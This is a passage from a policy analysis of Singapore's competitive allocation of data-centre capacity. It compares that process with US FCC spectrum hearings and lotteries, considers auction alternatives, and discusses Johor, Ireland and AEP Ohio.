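PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. A centre with 50 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.25 draws 62.5 MW, and the extra 12.5 MW goes mainly on cooling. PUE can worsen even when a centre uses less electricity. If this centre installed more efficient servers that needed only 40 MW, and the other 12.5 MW stayed the same, its PUE would rise to 1.31 although it used 10 MW less. Both calls therefore asked for efficient servers as well.

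A right to 50 MW of data centre capacity keeps its value better than a right to a particular set of chips, because the operator or its customers can install better chips when they appear and get more computing from the same electricity. Similarly, a mobile operator with better coding can send more data over the same frequencies. In this respect, the capacity Singapore allocates is more like spectrum than compute is.

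All four winners in 2026 mainly rent out space to other companies. Officials therefore chose who would build the data centres but let the market determine who would use most of the computing power.

### How the agencies weighed the criteria

The published terms of the two calls give no weights for the selection criteria. For the second call, the agencies say only that they will assess applications "holistically" on strategic value, economic contribution and sustainability. The PUE limit and the 50% green energy rule are numerical, but they are minimum requirements that serious applicants could be expected to meet. The choice among more than 20 proposals probably depended largely on the parts that are hardest to measure, such as a research partnership or a contribution to Singapore's standing as an AI hub.

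The agencies have also kept some discretion. Before the pilot, they proposed to approve at most three applications of 10 to 30 MW each, according to Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022). They picked four winners, and IMDA's *Call for Application* confirms that all four awards became final. A company with an exceptional proposal can also negotiate with EDB under a scheme separate from the competition.

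In 2026 each of the four winners got exactly 50 MW. Companies with different customers are unlikely to all have the same ideal size, so the equal shares look like an administrative compromise.

### Hearings and lotteries in the United States

American officials spent decades choosing among applicants in a similar way. A 1945 Supreme Court decision required the FCC to consider competing applications for the same frequency together, which it did in hearings that resembled trials. In 1965 it published its criteria for broadcasters, including whether an applicant already owned other media, whether the owners would run the station themselves, what programmes they planned and how they had behaved as broadcasters. The FCC gave these criteria no numerical weights either.

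The hearings were slow, and some applicants tried to influence the commissioners in private. In 1957 the FCC awarded Boston's Channel 5 to a newspaper company whose publisher had lunched with the commission's chairman while the case was pending. Appeals and new hearings followed until 1972, when a rival group took over the channel. In 1958 a commissioner resigned after an investigation found that he had taken money from a lawyer who was helping the winner of a Miami channel.

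It was also doubtful whether the criteria picked better broadcasters. In 1993 an appeals court struck down the preference for owners who promised to run their own stations. The FCC had no good evidence that such stations served the public better, and a winner could sell the station after a year.

For mobile telephones, the FCC offered two licences in each city and reserved one for a local telephone company. In 1982 it received about 200 applications for the 30 largest cities, and more for the next groups of cities. It switched to lotteries for the smaller markets, but these attracted nearly 400,000 applications, because firms sold ready-made applications to people who had never run a telephone network. The applications took time to check, and a lottery still took more than a year on average, compared with about two years for a hearing. Many winners resold their licences, as the Cape Cod partnership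 did.

### Which of these faults Singapore shares

Singapore has avoided the flood of speculative applications that the American spectrum lotteries attracted. Applicants have to show that they can build and run a large data centre. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* puts construction costs at $14.53 a watt, or about $730 million for 50 MW. A requirement this expensive to meet keeps out the dentists and pensioners who entered the lotteries, and would do so under almost any method of selection.

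The contests have been fairly quick. The pilot took a year from opening to provisional award, and the second call took less than nine months. No losing applicant has held up an award for fifteen years, as one did in Boston.

Most of the delay has come before and between the contests. The pause began in 2019, and the first provisional awards came in July 2023. The agencies then hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*. The second call opened 29 months after those awards. Koh (2026) reports in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* that Equinix expects to open the data centre it won in 2023 by the end of 2026. The two calls awarded about 280 MW in the seven years after 2019, or 40 MW a year, whereas approvals averaged more than 150 MW a year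 in the five years before the pause.

Applications for the pilot closed on 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the pilot's terms do not mention AI. A general weakness of choosing by published criteria is that officials have to decide what matters before they know how the industry will change. An operator that wins capacity by outbidding others can change its plans more easily than one that wins it by promising a particular use.

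It is still unclear how much more capacity companies can expect. In May 2024 the government set a goal of at least 300 MW more, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025). When a member of parliament asked in September 2026 whether the government would revise that figure, the digital ministry promised room for growth but gave no new number (MDDI, 2026). EDB plans to consider the need for another call in 18 to 24 months.

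Lobbying is harder to assess. Singapore has a strong reputation for honest government, and nothing in the record of the two calls resembles the Boston lunches. But applicants have a strong reason to court officials when the criteria have no published weights, and EDB's main job is to maintain good relations with the companies it has to choose among. Temasek, the state's investment company, is the largest shareholder in Keppel and has long been an indirect owner of ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. Both companies may well have had the best proposals, but outsiders cannot check this without published scores.

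The second call probably favoured established companies. Applicants had to register their interest within four days of the launch, according to IMDA's *Call for Application* page for that round. All four winners already ran data centres in Singapore.

A small state has some advantages in running such a competition. The same government controls the land, promotes investment and writes the energy rules, so a winner does not have to persuade a city council and a separate power regulator afterwards. Companies also expect to deal with the same officials again. Equinix won in both rounds, and a company that broke its promises after the first would presumably have had less success in the second. The disadvantage is that a company in dispute with these officials has no others in Singapore to turn to.

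### From promises to licence conditions

The American preference for owner-managers failed partly because winners did not have to keep their promises for long. Singapore has tried to prevent the same problem with the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) explains that promises about strategy, the economy or green energy that a company makes in exchange for capacity can become conditions of its licence. Lee's *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026) reports that IMDA can fine companies that break the new rules up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

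Some promises will be easier to enforce than others. IMDA can measure a data centre's PUE, and fuel invoices show how much biomethane it bought. It is much harder to decide whether a research partnership has achieved enough. The 2026 winners also promised that all their computing equipment would be energy-efficient, but their customers own much of it. Operators raised this problem when the ministry consulted them on the bill. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says the government will not initially impose a general rule on the efficiency of such equipment.

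Resale is less of a danger than it was in the lotteries, because the award depends on a particular proposal and the winner has to build something. But a company's owners can still sell its rights by selling the company. A group led by the investment firm Blackstone bought AirTrunk in 2024, a year after AirTrunk and ByteDance won their share of the pilot. AirTrunk was a large international business, so the Singapore project can have accounted for only a small part of the price. Under the new law, IMDA will at least learn of such sales, because licensed companies have to report changes of ownership of 5% or more.

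### What an auction would have revealed

The agencies did not explain in the terms of either call why they had decided against an auction. Singapore has used auctions elsewhere. Since 1990 it has made drivers bid for a limited number of ten-year certificates to own a car, and a certificate has often cost more than S$100,000. IMDA has also auctioned spectrum, although it chose the winners of the first nationwide 5G licences in 2020 mainly by comparing their proposals.

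The most likely reason the government didn't sell the capacity to the highest bidder is that it cares about things a bid in money leaves out. The company that would pay the most for 50 MW may not be the one that trains local engineers or tests low-carbon fuel. The government may also have wanted a mix of American, Chinese and local companies. A high price would also have fitted poorly with EDB's efforts to attract the same companies to other projects.

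An auction would have shown how much more a megawatt is worth in Singapore than elsewhere. Singapore received more than 20 proposals, so demand clearly exceeded supply, but the number of proposals doesn't show by how much, because submitting one costs little compared with building a data centre. The limit is probably too strict if companies would pay far more for capacity than it costs to bring additional clean power to the island. If they would pay almost nothing, the choice of winners makes little difference.

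The government could also combine minimum standards with an auction. It could admit only proposals that met its rules on PUE and green energy, and give bidders credit for other benefits. Suppose company A would pay up to $90 million for 50 MW and offers no research, while company B would pay up to $60 million and fund research worth $50 million to Singapore.

| Method | Winner | What Singapore receives |
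|---|---|---|
| Comparative selection without a fee | B | Research worth $50 million |
| Auction on price alone | A | About $60 million |
| Auction with a $50 million credit for research | B | Research worth $50 million, plus about $40 million |

In the last row, A drops out at $90 million, which B can match with only $40 million plus its credit. B still gains $20 million, compared with $60 million if it gets the capacity for free. Officials would have to value the research in advance, and they could easily get it wrong. They also make this judgement in a comparative selection, where nobody else can see it.

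### Across the strait in Johor

Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. By industry estimates, Johor had about 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021 and more than 1,300 MW in 2024, including planned and unfinished projects. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) says Singapore's pause redirected hyperscalers to Malaysia and cites a forecast that Johor will have 60% of Malaysian capacity by 2030.

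The pause cannot explain all of this growth. If Singapore had kept approving data centres at its old rate, it would have added roughly 770 MW in five years. Malaysia also has cheaper land, construction and electricity, and the AI boom would have brought it some business anyway. Even so, Singapore's refusals probably explain why so much of the construction is just over the border. A data centre 60 kilometres away adds less than a thousandth of a second to a message and its reply, so a bank in Singapore can use it for most purposes.

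The move to Johor may have raised emissions. Generating a kilowatt-hour emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide in Singapore and more than 0.7 in peninsular Malaysia, which burns a lot of coal. A data centre that draws 100 MW all year would therefore emit about 350,000 tonnes in Singapore and over 600,000 in Johor. The pause reduced the load on Singapore's grid but was a poor way to protect the climate.

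Malaysia has since begun restricting data centres that are not for AI. Thailand froze approvals for new projects in 2026 while it worked on national standards, according to Lee. Companies therefore have fewer places to go, but some members of Singapore's parliament still worried that the new licensing rules would drive investment to rival countries.

### Conditions in Ireland and a price in Ohio

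Ireland has a similar shortage but does not hold a competition. Data centres use more than a fifth of its electricity, and for several years the grid operator in effect refused to connect new ones around Dublin. A policy the energy regulator adopted in December 2025 requires a new data centre to provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its maximum demand. Within six years, the data centre must also cover 80% of its yearly use with electricity from additional Irish renewable projects. The grid operators can still take local bottlenecks into account.

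Nobody in Ireland has to judge whose research programme is best. If generators cost $1 million a megawatt, a data centre that draws up to 60 MW would need to spend about $60 million on them. That might put off as many companies as an auction price of $60 million would, but the money would buy additional power supply. A spectrum regulator does not have this option, because applicants cannot bring their own frequencies. However, many data centres in Ireland will probably choose gas generators, which add to the country's emissions whenever they run.

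The power company AEP Ohio uses a price to discourage companies from asking for more capacity than they need. Since July 2025, new data centres above 25 MW have had to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. After the rule took effect, pending requests to AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW.

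Singapore might learn from this. Its data centres used 3.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, according to W.Media, an average of less than 390 MW. In 2021 they had room for about 1,000 MW of computing equipment, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). Some of the gap is unavoidable, because new buildings fill up gradually and operators need a reserve for busy hours. But EDB's published terms for the two calls include no charge for megawatts that a winner leaves idle.
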